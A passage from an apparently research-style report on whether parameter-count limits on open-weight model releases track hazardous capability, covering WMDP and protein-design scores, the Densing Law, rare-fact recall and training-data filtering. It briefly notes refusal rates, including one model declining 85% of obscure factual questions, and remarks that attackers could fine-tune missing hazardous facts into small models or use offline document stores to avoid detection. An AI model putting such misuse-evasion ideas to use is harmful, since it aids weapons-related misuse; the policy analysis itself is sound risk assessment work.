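
In Qwen3 and gpt-oss, the largest model's score is more than double that of the next size down, a far wider relative gap than between the largest Llama or Qwen 2.5 models on WMDP. The test conditions may explain part of this gap. Quan and colleagues gave each open model one attempt and at most 2,048 tokens, so a model that reasoned at length could run out of tokens before producing a sequence. The smaller gpt-oss model produced a sequence of valid length for 30% of requests, and the larger did so for 74%. The checks are also only computer predictions, and nobody made the proteins, so the scores do not show that any of them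 would work.

Google's closed Gemini 3 models show the reverse order, with Gemini 3 Flash, the faster and cheaper tier, scoring 50.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 28.5%. Pro refused 27.1% of requests and Flash 6.7%, but this explains only part of the gap. On the requests each model did not refuse, Flash still scored about 54% and Pro about 39%. By this measure, a developer that released Flash and withheld Pro would have released the more hazardous model.

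The largest open models of late 2026 score closer together, at least on general laboratory knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 of them on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions on routine laboratory work. For each question, a model must pick every correct statement and no wrong one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored highest, with 59.3%, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max with 59.0%, and the weakest model scored 43.2%. Reflection's own Beam, with 501 billion parameters, scored 48.5%. Meta had earlier tested gpt-oss-120b, which has less than a quarter of Beam's parameters, and it scored about a point lower, at 47.4%.

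All 13 models scored above 33%, the score expert biologists achieved on questions in their own fields. A threshold at expert level on this test would therefore not distinguish among the models. The test covers neither laboratory work nor harmful assistance, so Reflection AI does not treat it as a measure of danger.

### Ordering and separation in open families

In both families that FAR.AI tested, larger models had more hazardous knowledge, and the newer open families show the same pattern on protein design. The exceptions are the Llama phishing result, which the choice of judge and victim could plausibly explain, and Gemini, whose parameter counts are secret. Within an open family, the largest model is probably the one that knows most about weapons.

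The separation claim depends on a threshold, and nobody has set one on WMDP. To justify withholding only Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would have to fall between 83% and 85% in biology, 67% and 73% in chemistry, or 56% and 62% in cybersecurity. Both the 405B and 70B models would exceed a biology threshold of 80%, and neither would reach one of 90%. The two largest Qwen 2.5 models are similarly close, only two or three points apart in every subject.

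Withholding the 405B model would also have kept little knowledge from the public once Qwen 2.5 72B was available. Qwen's largest model has less than a fifth as many parameters as Llama 405B, but it scored within a point of it in biology and cybersecurity and nine points lower in chemistry. In its own assessment, Meta found no significant uplift from either the 70B or the 405B model and judged the risk of release to be low. It published the weights of both.

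## The falling parameter count needed for a given benchmark score

The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models came out within a few months of one another, so comparing them shows how hazardous knowledge rises with size at roughly one point in time. The stability claim is about whether an ability that takes 70 billion parameters this year will still take 70 billion next year. Researchers have mostly studied this with general benchmarks, such as exam questions and programming problems, because years of scores are available for many models. On these benchmarks, the parameter count needed for a fixed score has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

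### How to calculate capability density

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective size as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score. Capability density is the effective size divided by the actual parameter count, so a 4B model with an effective size of 12B has a density of 3.

The calculation needs a curve linking the size of the reference models to their benchmark scores. Xiao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, trained six reference models on the same data, with 5 million to 828 million parameters. Most models this small do no better than guessing on the benchmarks, so their scores don't show the effect of size. The group therefore linked size to loss, and then loss to score. Loss here measures how low a probability a model assigns to the correct worked answer to a question, and it falls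 smoothly as models grow.

For the first link they fitted this equation, in which N is the parameter count, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants:

loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

The first term shrinks as the model gets bigger and the second as it trains on more text. The second link is an S-shaped curve:

score = d + c ÷ (1 + e^(−γ × (loss − l)))

The curve is flat at the bottom, where models guess, and flat again near the highest attainable score. The constant d sets its floor, c its height, l its midpoint and γ its steepness. The group fitted the curve to stronger models from its own MiniCPM family, with 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters. As a check, the group fitted the curve only to models below 4 billion parameters and found that it predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

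To find a model's density, Xiao and colleagues run the two equations backwards. They take its benchmark score, read the corresponding loss off the S-shaped curve, and solve the first equation for N, assuming that the reference model trained on D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

effective size = ((loss − b × D₀^(−β)) ÷ a)^(−1/α)

density = effective size ÷ actual parameter count

"Densing Law of LLMs" estimates the density of 29 open models released since Meta's first Llama in February 2023. A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number the model actually has. The paper measures performance on five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The first Llama had a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B, released in mid-2024, had a density of about 3.

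### The trend and a worked example

Xiao and colleagues then fitted a line to the highest density any model had reached by each date:

ln(maximum density) = At + B

Here t is the number of days since the first Llama's release, B sets the starting level and A is the growth rate. The fit gave A ≈ 0.0073 per day. Density doubles when A × t grows by ln 2, or 0.693, which takes 0.693 ÷ 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. The preprint's headline figure is slightly longer, at 3.3 months (about 100 days). The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University.

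If density doubles every T months, the parameter count needed for a fixed score halves in the same time:

parameters needed after t months = parameters needed now × 2^(−t/T)

With T = 3.5 months, a year contains 3.4 doublings, which cut the required parameter count by a factor of 10.8. A score that needs 405B parameters today would need about 38B in a year and 3.5B in two years. With the preprint's 3.3 months, it would need about 33B and 2.6B.

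One pair of models in the preprint shows the trend on a smaller scale. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, had about 35% as many parameters as Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, but performed roughly as well. With a doubling time of 95 days, a model released four months later should need 40% as many parameters.

Llama 3.1 405B was less dense than the best models of its day, because developers seldom have the resources to optimise training fully at that scale. The worked example assumes it was equally dense, so a smaller model could match it sooner than the formula implies. The growth rate has also changed before. On a single benchmark of general knowledge, Xiao and colleagues estimate that A was only 0.0048 before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a doubling time of 144 days. The published fit ends in April 2025, so it provides no direct evidence about the models of 2026.

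### A similar rate in 5,000 open models

A simpler method, which needs no reference models, gives almost the same rate. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of the policy institute RAND used scores for more than 5,000 open models, downloaded from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Puri averaged each model's results on six benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models above a given average and found the 25th percentile of their sizes, so a quarter of those models were that size or smaller.

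Puri repeated this for averages of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, when the best model on the leaderboard scored 52%. The required size fell at every level. At 35% it fell about tenfold in a year, or by half every 3.6 months. Puri found similar declines on each of the six benchmarks separately.

The 25th percentile is less sensitive than the maximum density to a single unusually good model, but it depends on which models people submit. Many new small models scoring just above the pass mark would lower it even if the best small model had not improved. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the fall probably took place mostly in 2024, earlier than the publication date suggests.

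Puri also followed Meta's Llama models in three size ranges. Scores in all three rose steadily from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3, and their averages converged towards about 45%. This convergence would count against both the separation claim and the stability claim if the averages measured danger. However, similar averages do not show that models are equally dangerous, because the scores of Llama 3.1's 8B, 70B and 405B models still differed clearly on most of the hazardous-knowledge questions.

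### How soon frontier performance reaches a home computer

*Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, published by Epoch AI in August 2025, estimated when people can run an open-weight model of a given ability on their own machines. It compared the best model of any kind with the best open-weight model that fits on a single gaming graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, can hold about 40 billion parameters at roughly half a byte each. The previous card's limit was about 28 billion.

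Epoch AI fitted a line to each group's best scores over time and measured how many months apart the lines were.

| Measure | Average lag of the home-computer model |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of several tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between pairs of answers) | 12.4 months |

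Part of the progress came from the larger card. Comparing models of the same size is a fairer test of the stability claim, and Epoch AI's data allow this at about 32 billion parameters.

| Model of about 32B | Release | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | January 2025 | 62% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | April 2025 | 67% |
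| EXAONE 4.0 32B, with reasoning | July 2025 | 74% |

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 47% in February 2024, and OpenAI's o1 reached 75% in December 2024. The 32B models therefore made the same gain about seven months later.

The August 2025 estimate is still the latest for consumer hardware on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which lists work up to late October 2026. More recent comparisons suggest that progress has continued. In Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best score for a model that runs on a MacBook Pro rises from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in 24 months.

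The lag is shorter for open models of any size, including those that need a data centre. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months from January to May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that two recent open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, were 93 and 177 days behind. These figures measure how quickly open developers catch up with closed ones, possibly by building very large models, so they cannot replace a newer estimate for small models.

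### Why the required size has fallen

Longer training is the easiest cause to measure. Under a rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla model of 2022, about 20 training tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often train small models for much longer to save on running costs. Epoch AI found that the ratio of tokens to active parameters in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's underlying data include these models:

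| Model | Release | Training tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 22 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 214 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 554 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen2.5 32B has half the parameters of the first 65B Llama but took over six times as much compute to train. The table also helps explain why Llama 3.1 405B had a modest density. It was trained on about as many tokens as Llama 3 70B but has nearly six times as many parameters.

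This suggests that developers have partly replaced parameters with more training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied some 7,000 models and training checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. They used earlier models to estimate the highest score that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, later models stayed within that limit about as often as the estimate predicted, with an error below 2%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. Outside mathematics, the compute needed for a given score may therefore have been much more stable than the parameter count.

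Training compute does not explain all of the fall in parameter count. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and the original GPT-4 scores 126. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with less than a quarter of the compute it used for GPT-4.

Better data is one reason models need fewer parameters to reach a given benchmark score. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to larger and cleaner training sets. They contrast the first Llama's 1.4 trillion training tokens with Llama 3's 15 trillion carefully filtered ones.

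Epoch AI lists distillation among the reasons that models running on consumer hardware soon match frontier models, but Xiao and colleagues found that it usually lowers density (capability per parameter). They compared five smaller models with the larger ones from which developers had distilled or pruned them (pruning removes the less useful parts of a network). Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the other four had too little training after compression.

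The two findings are compatible because a distilled 3B model can be better than an ordinary 3B model and still have less ability per parameter than its 8B parent. For the stability claim, the comparison with other models of the same size matters more, and distillation can greatly improve a model's score in that comparison. For example, DeepSeek trained the second model in the 32B table, a Qwen model, on the outputs of its much larger R1, and it scored 15 points higher than Qwen2.5 32B.

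Training on R1's outputs also led the smaller model to reason at length before answering. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, before any such training, so their trend leaves out most of this gain. Reasoning also takes more computation, which a parameter count does not measure, because the model generates many more tokens per question. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a future measure of density should use the computation a model performs when answering instead of its size.

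### Objections to the trend

Small models may score well partly because their developers trained them on the benchmark questions or on close imitations. Xiao and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models for this reason, but they acknowledge that some developers add similar material during pre-training. Puri and Epoch AI give the same warning, and Epoch AI thinks the lag to consumer hardware may be somewhat longer than it estimated.

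Users' votes are harder to prepare for, and LM Arena, which ranks models by those votes, shows the longest lag of Epoch AI's four measures. Microsoft's Phi 4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, above the 54% of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from six months earlier. But in users' votes it ranked below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was then 18 months old. Google's Gemma 3 27B did better in the votes, where it tied with OpenAI's o3-mini, than on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 43% against o3-mini's 77%. Even without contamination, the date at which a small model "catches up" depends heavily on the test.

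The choice of reference models affects the growth rate of density as well as its level. The last step of the calculation raises a quantity to the power −1/α, so a small α turns a modest improvement in loss into a large increase in effective size. All else equal, halving α would double A and halve the doubling time. The calculation also assumes 1 trillion training tokens, and under the fitted equation even an infinitely large reference model trained on that much data cannot reduce its loss below b × D₀^(−β). As strong models trained on 15 trillion or more tokens approach that floor, their effective size grows without limit. Xiao and colleagues state that their growth rate depends on both the benchmarks and the reference models. Puri's similar result, which uses neither reference models nor a loss equation, makes it unlikely that these choices created the trend.

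The Densing Law follows only the densest model at each date, and most models fall below its line. This is a reasonable choice for misuse, since an attacker can download whichever open model works best. But the best score in a large group is partly luck. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) calls this a winner's curse, because the first model to pass a threshold tends to be one whose test result happened to be high. This effect would make small models appear to reach each score somewhat early.

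### Whether dangerous abilities shrink as fast

The most important doubt about the stability claim is whether general scores are a good guide to scores on dangerous capabilities. Open models are further behind closed ones in cyberattack than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models on an index of cyber tests and found a lag of six to seven months. In May, Epoch AI had found a lag of four months in general ability. The two estimates cover different periods, and neither holds model size constant.

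*AssayBench* (2026) tested successive generations of Qwen models, all with about 8 billion parameters, on questions drawn from a database of biological screening experiments. Scores rose with each generation. Newer models might better understand how cells respond, or their training data might have covered more of the experiments. The questions concern ordinary biology, so the result shows only that progress at a fixed size extends to a specialised scientific field.

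The hazardous-knowledge scores described earlier changed much less. On the WMDP questions, Meta's Code World Model scored within three points of the older, equally large Qwen2.5 32B in both biology and cybersecurity, whereas models of this size gained 27 points on GPQA Diamond in under a year. Code World Model specialises in programming and different groups ran the tests, so this one pair of models cannot establish that hazardous knowledge is stable. But stored knowledge may well follow a different pattern from reasoning, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) detected no gain over time in how well models of a fixed size recall rare facts.

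gpt-oss-20b did better than Llama 70B on the toxin-design test, which requires more than recall and was scored by software. Llama 70B has more than three times as many parameters and came out at least eight months earlier.

The model size needed for persuasion may already be so low that further reductions matter little. Puri cites an experiment in which models as small as 7B were more persuasive on political issues than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. Puri also calculated the computing power needed for fraud and disinformation campaigns and found that models under 30B could run nearly all of them on consumer-grade hardware. The calculation assumes that such models are good enough for the work, which Puri says nobody has fully shown.

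### How long a size limit stays valid

The stability claim is false for general benchmarks. Contamination and selection may exaggerate the rate, but they are unlikely to account for a tenfold annual fall that two quite different methods both found. For dangerous abilities, the rate is unknown, though there is probably also a fall where the task depends on reasoning.

If the general rate did apply, it would limit how much time a developer gains by withholding its largest model. The delay before a model the size of the next one down reaches the same level is:

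delay = doubling time × log₂(larger parameter count ÷ smaller parameter count)

Llama 3.1 405B has 5.8 times as many parameters as the 70B model, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. If density doubles every 3.5 months, a 70B model could match the 405B model about nine months later, so withholding the 405B model would have delayed access to its level of ability by about that long. This estimate assumes that both models start with the same density and that someone trains and releases the later 70B model.

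A general rule that any model under 70B is safe to release goes out of date as newer models achieve the same ability with fewer parameters. At the 3.5-month halving rate, a developer using this rule would have to lower the limit to about 6.5B after one year to exclude the same level of ability. The trend does not make already public models more capable, so it does not affect a finding that a particular 70B model is below a hazard threshold.

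## Rare facts: an ability that still depends on parameter count

The parameter count needed for a given score on general benchmarks has fallen about tenfold a year, but recall of rare facts seems to be an exception. A model can learn a better method for solving mathematics problems, which may take no extra parameters. But to give the founding year of a small town in Maine, it must either look the year up or have stored it during training, and storage takes parameters. If some dangerous work depends on such facts, the stability claim could hold for those hazards and fail for others.

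### How many facts fit in a parameter

The facts in ordinary training text are hard to count, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. Each had a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The researchers turned these details into short English biographies and trained models from scratch only on those biographies. A model cannot deduce a random birth date, so apart from lucky guesses, its correct answers must be memorized.

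The possible combinations of details number about 2.1 × 10¹⁴. Picking out one of them takes log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴), or 47.6, bits of information. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a model's weights must hold at least roughly this many bits:

bits stored = N × [log₂(N₀ ÷ e^p) + log₂(S₀ ÷ e^q)]

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ the number of combinations of details. The model's loss is p on the names and q on the details. The second term is zero if the model guesses the details at random (e^q = S₀) and 47.6 bits per person if it recalls them perfectly (q = 0). With 10 million people, perfect recall also adds 4 bits per name, for a total of 516 million bits.

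Capacity is the number of bits stored divided by the parameter count. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter across models of 1 million to 500 million parameters and never exceeded 2.3. The 10 million biographies therefore need a model of roughly 260 million parameters. The model's depth and width made no difference, and the Llama and Mistral designs did about as well as GPT-2's.

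Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact was presented 100 times during training. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for facts presented 100 times fell twentyfold, though marking the useful text with a special token limited the drop to a factor of two. Developers can therefore change how much a model of a given size remembers, up to a limit.

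Other methods give different estimates of the ceiling. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates 3.6 bits per parameter, based on models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small models trained on random labels. All three studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, which matters more for the stability claim than the exact constant. None tested models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the result to a 70B or 405B model is an extrapolation.

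At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Real 7B models store much less, partly because common facts appear many times in ordinary training text while rare ones appear only a few times.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 dense open models, from 1B to 405B parameters, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Model size and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten times the parameters raised accuracy by 0.22 in the Llama family, and ten times the literature raised it by about 0.08. By these figures, a topic with a tenth of the literature needs a model about 2.3 times as large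 for equally accurate recall.

### Recall at seven grades of obscurity

The broadest test of rare facts in released models is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li of Pine AI published in April 2026. It has 1,400 questions, split evenly into seven grades of obscurity. The test assigns grades using six models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the grade of the smallest model that answers it correctly, and the top grade holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. A later revision drops 89 ambiguous questions and scores each model by averaging its percentage of correct answers across the grades.

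The table gives an example from each grade and the percentage of questions that three open models answered correctly.

| Grade | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V3 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 51 | 81 | 96 |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 26 | 57 | 89 |
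| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 3 | 22 | 64 |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 1 | 5 | 23 |
| 7 | Country of the mountain Tadekho Hill | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The gap between sizes depends on how obscure the facts are. The 8B and 70B models are three points apart on grade 2 and 31 points apart on grade 4. On grade 5, the 671B model leads the 70B model by 42 points. If a hazard depended on facts about that obscure, a threshold could fall between two neighbouring sizes, as the separation claim requires. But every size in the table would have the facts for a hazard that depended only on grade 2.

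Averaged over the grades, scores rise steadily with the logarithm of size. Bojie Li fitted this line to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, where N is the parameter count in billions:

share answered correctly = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explains 91% of the variation in scores. The next table compares the fitted line with the measured scores.

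| Parameter count | Expected score | Measured scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 38.6% | Llama 3.1 8B: 39.2% |
| 70B | 53.5% | Llama 3.1 70B: 52.2%; Llama 3.3 70B: 56.8% |
| 405B | 65.7% | Hermes 3: 45.6%; Hermes 4: 52.2% |

Outside developers made the two Hermes models by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, and Bojie Li did not test Meta's own version. Neither Hermes model beat Llama 3.1 70B, despite having almost six times as many parameters. Fine-tuning may have damaged their recall or made them less likely to answer. The fit also leaves out some models that refused too often or that later training had degraded, so size predicts any given model's recall less well than the 91% suggests.

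Models of equal size also score differently because of their training. Among those with about 8 billion parameters, scores range from 34.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 45.9% for Ministral 8B. On the fitted line, that difference corresponds to a fivefold change in size.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in recall, and the active count explained 41%. This makes sense if a model stores its facts across all its experts, including those that are inactive for a given token. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same in synthetic tests, where a model with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8% of its parameters at a time. However, the active counts in Bojie Li's sample fall in a narrow range, which would make them look like a weaker predictor in any case.

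The gpt-oss pair is a separate check because *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* lists both models as dense and so leaves them out of that comparison. The fitted lines predict a 12-point gap from the models' total parameter counts and a two-point gap from their active parameter counts. The larger model scored 56.4% and the smaller scored 43.5%, a gap of 13 points.

### Recall at a fixed size over time

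To test the stability claim for facts, Bojie Li added release dates to the fit:

share answered correctly = a + b × log₁₀(N) + c × months

If the density trend applied to facts, the effective size of a model with a fixed parameter count would double every 3.5 months, so c would equal b × log₁₀(2) ÷ 3.5. In the first version of the paper, the predicted gain was 0.0117 (1.17 percentage points) a month, and the measured change was −0.0010, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the revised version, which covers 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the predicted gain is +0.0129 and the measured change is +0.0013 (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to +0.0033). The measured change is now positive, but it is still close to zero and far below the prediction.

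Bojie Li ran the same calculation on other benchmarks, using scores that developers had published.

| Test | Open models | Variation explained by size | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |
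| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 91% | 0.09 |

At a fixed parameter count, scores have risen faster on tests that reward reasoning more. Bojie Li explains this by distinguishing factual ability, the recall of things a model cannot derive, from procedural ability, the skill of applying general methods to many cases. Training can find a more compact version of a method but cannot compress a random date.

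The SimpleQA result is useful despite its small sample. Bojie Li discarded questions that a smaller grading model answered and a larger one missed, which makes the test's scores depend partly on model size. SimpleQA has no such filter, and its scores hardly moved either.

Slow progress remains possible. Without the six models below 1 billion parameters, the estimated gain rises to 0.20 points a month, just short of statistical significance. At a fixed active parameter count, recall improved by 0.84 points a month, probably because newer models more often have many inactive experts. A user who cares about speed therefore gets more knowledge from a newer model, but needs more memory to run it.

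The test also follows the average model, whereas the Densing Law follows the best model at each date. Bojie Li's list of scores allows a rough check on the best models. In April 2024, Llama 3 8B recalled as much as the line predicts for a model 2.1 times its size. About two years later, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, recalled as much as the line predicts for a model 5.4 times its size. That is a 2.6-fold improvement, whereas doubling every 3.5 months would have produced a more than hundredfold improvement.

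If the average trend continues, a size limit would delay access to rare facts much longer than access to reasoning. The fitted line puts a 405B model 12 points above a 70B model. Later 70B models would take about three years to close that gap if they improved by 0.33 points a month, the top of the confidence interval, compared with about nine months at the density rate.

Models may, however, store many facts they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall is the bottleneck. If so, better training could improve a small model's answers without adding parameters. Reasoning before answering helps a little. Across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, the average gain was 2.3 points, but there was no gain on the most obscure questions.

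### An outside check of the test

The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* attracted attention mainly for its estimates of closed models' parameter counts, which Bojie Li inferred from the models' scores using the fitted line. Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found serious faults in these estimates.

One fault was that the released code raised negative scores to zero, although Bojie Li had written that they stayed negative. A wrong answer lost a point at that stage, so a small model that guessed freely could score below zero on the hard grades. The change raised small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to size, so a closed model's high score gave too large an estimate of its size. The researchers also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including many about people who share a name with another researcher.

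Correcting both faults cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The researchers did not trust the corrected estimate either, and took the change as a sign that the method was unreliable for closed models.

Bojie Li accepted the criticism. Li explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, that nobody else had reviewed the work, and that Li had known it was premature. Li also conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version removes the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the scoring dispute irrelevant, and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

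Refusals add to the uncertainty for closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of grade 5 questions and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85%, so refusals probably explain much of the drop.

The finding about time held up when the outside researchers adjusted for differences between developers and between model families, left out the models used to set the grades, and tried the scoring both ways. In every version, the monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero, compared with the predicted 1.17. A gain of 0.4 points a month would still add up to almost five points a year, so these checks rule out the density rate more firmly than they rule out slow improvement.

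### Which hazards depend on rare facts

None of these studies tested recall of rare facts about weapons, so what follows for danger is inference.

Biology and chemistry probably depend most on rare facts. Laboratory work can fail over details of one organism or material that appear in only a few papers. The stability claim is most likely to hold for practical problems of this kind, which the Virology Capabilities Test covers, and less likely to hold for the biology questions in WMDP. Llama 3.1 8B could answer many of the WMDP questions, even allowing for the help it got from the multiple-choice format, so many of the facts they test must be fairly common.

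Even in biology, some tasks depend more on method than on memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b did better than Llama 70B on the toxin-design test but worse on rare facts, where it scored 43.5% and Llama 70B scored 52.2% or 56.8%, depending on the release. The two models differ in much besides size, but the comparison shows that a model with weak recall can still perform well on a hazardous task.

Cyberattacks probably depend more on procedure than on rare facts. An attacker looking for a new flaw can often give the model the program, and the model must reason about the code, run tools and learn from failed attempts. Knowledge of obscure software helps, but much of it is in public documentation. Persuasion and fraud mostly need fluent language and common knowledge, which small models already have.

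A real attack may combine both kinds of ability. A small model that reasons well might plan most of a biological attack but lack one essential detail. The model's small size would protect the public only if the attacker could not get that detail elsewhere.

### Whether search can replace stored facts

Connecting a small model to web search or a collection of documents is the obvious way to supply facts it lacks. Earlier research reviewed by Smith and colleagues found that models recall facts reliably only about popular subjects and need retrieval for rare ones. Bojie Li likewise considers the test invalid if a model can search, since it could then score well without having stored the answers.

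None of the studies discussed here compares a small model with search to a larger model without it on a hazardous task. For published facts, search probably removes much of the larger model's advantage. Storing facts outside the model takes little space, since the 14 billion bits that would fill a 7B model take up less than 2 gigabytes on a disk. A local document collection also works offline, so no search company can notice suspicious queries.

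Search helps less when a model cannot form the right query or identify which of several conflicting sources is correct. Search also cannot supply practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Even expert virologists with internet access did poorly on the Virology Capabilities Test, so web access is not enough for that kind of problem. A larger model may do better on such problems if it has learned from hints scattered across many texts.

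In Meta's attack-planning study, the 70B and 405B Llama models both had web search, and neither gave significant uplift. Search may have compensated for the difference in stored knowledge, or neither model may have been capable enough for the difference to matter.

With open weights, users can also train missing facts into a small model. One per cent of a 7B model's theoretical capacity is 140 million bits, enough to store the details of nearly three million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. A specialised collection of facts could fit easily, although the model might need to train on each fact hundreds of times in varied wording. The storage limit restricts how much a small model can know across all subjects, but gives little assurance that it lacks knowledge of any particular one. To find out what an attacker could do with a small open model, testers need to give it search and relevant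 documents, and fine-tune it on the subject they are testing.

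## Models of equal size with different dangerous capability

If users can make a small model more dangerous by training missing facts into it, developers should be able to make a model less dangerous by leaving those facts out. Researchers can test this by comparing models that have the same parameter count and differ in one other way, so that any gap in capability can be attributed to that difference. Comparisons across sizes within a released family cannot show how much of a gap comes from parameter count, because larger models usually also differ in training compute, and often in data or fine-tuning. Researchers have made same-size comparisons most thoroughly for hazardous biology, by removing text from the training data, and for political persuasion, by changing how models are trained and prompted.

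### Training without documents on biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the same design and 550 billion tokens of training text, and varied only the contents of the text. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute led the work.

Their filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. It flags any document that contains at least two of the terms, about one in twelve. A small classifier can then restore the flagged documents it classes as harmless. The strong version skips the classifier and discards everything flagged. The weak version uses the classifier only in the last stage of training, which covers 50 billion tokens and includes extra science and exam-style text. Even with the classifier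 in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The table gives the share of documents removed and each model's scores, all in percentages. The general average covers four tests, including MMLU.

| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Documents removed, last stage | 0 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
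| WMDP biology, no shortcut questions | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP biology, no answer options shown | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| General average | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

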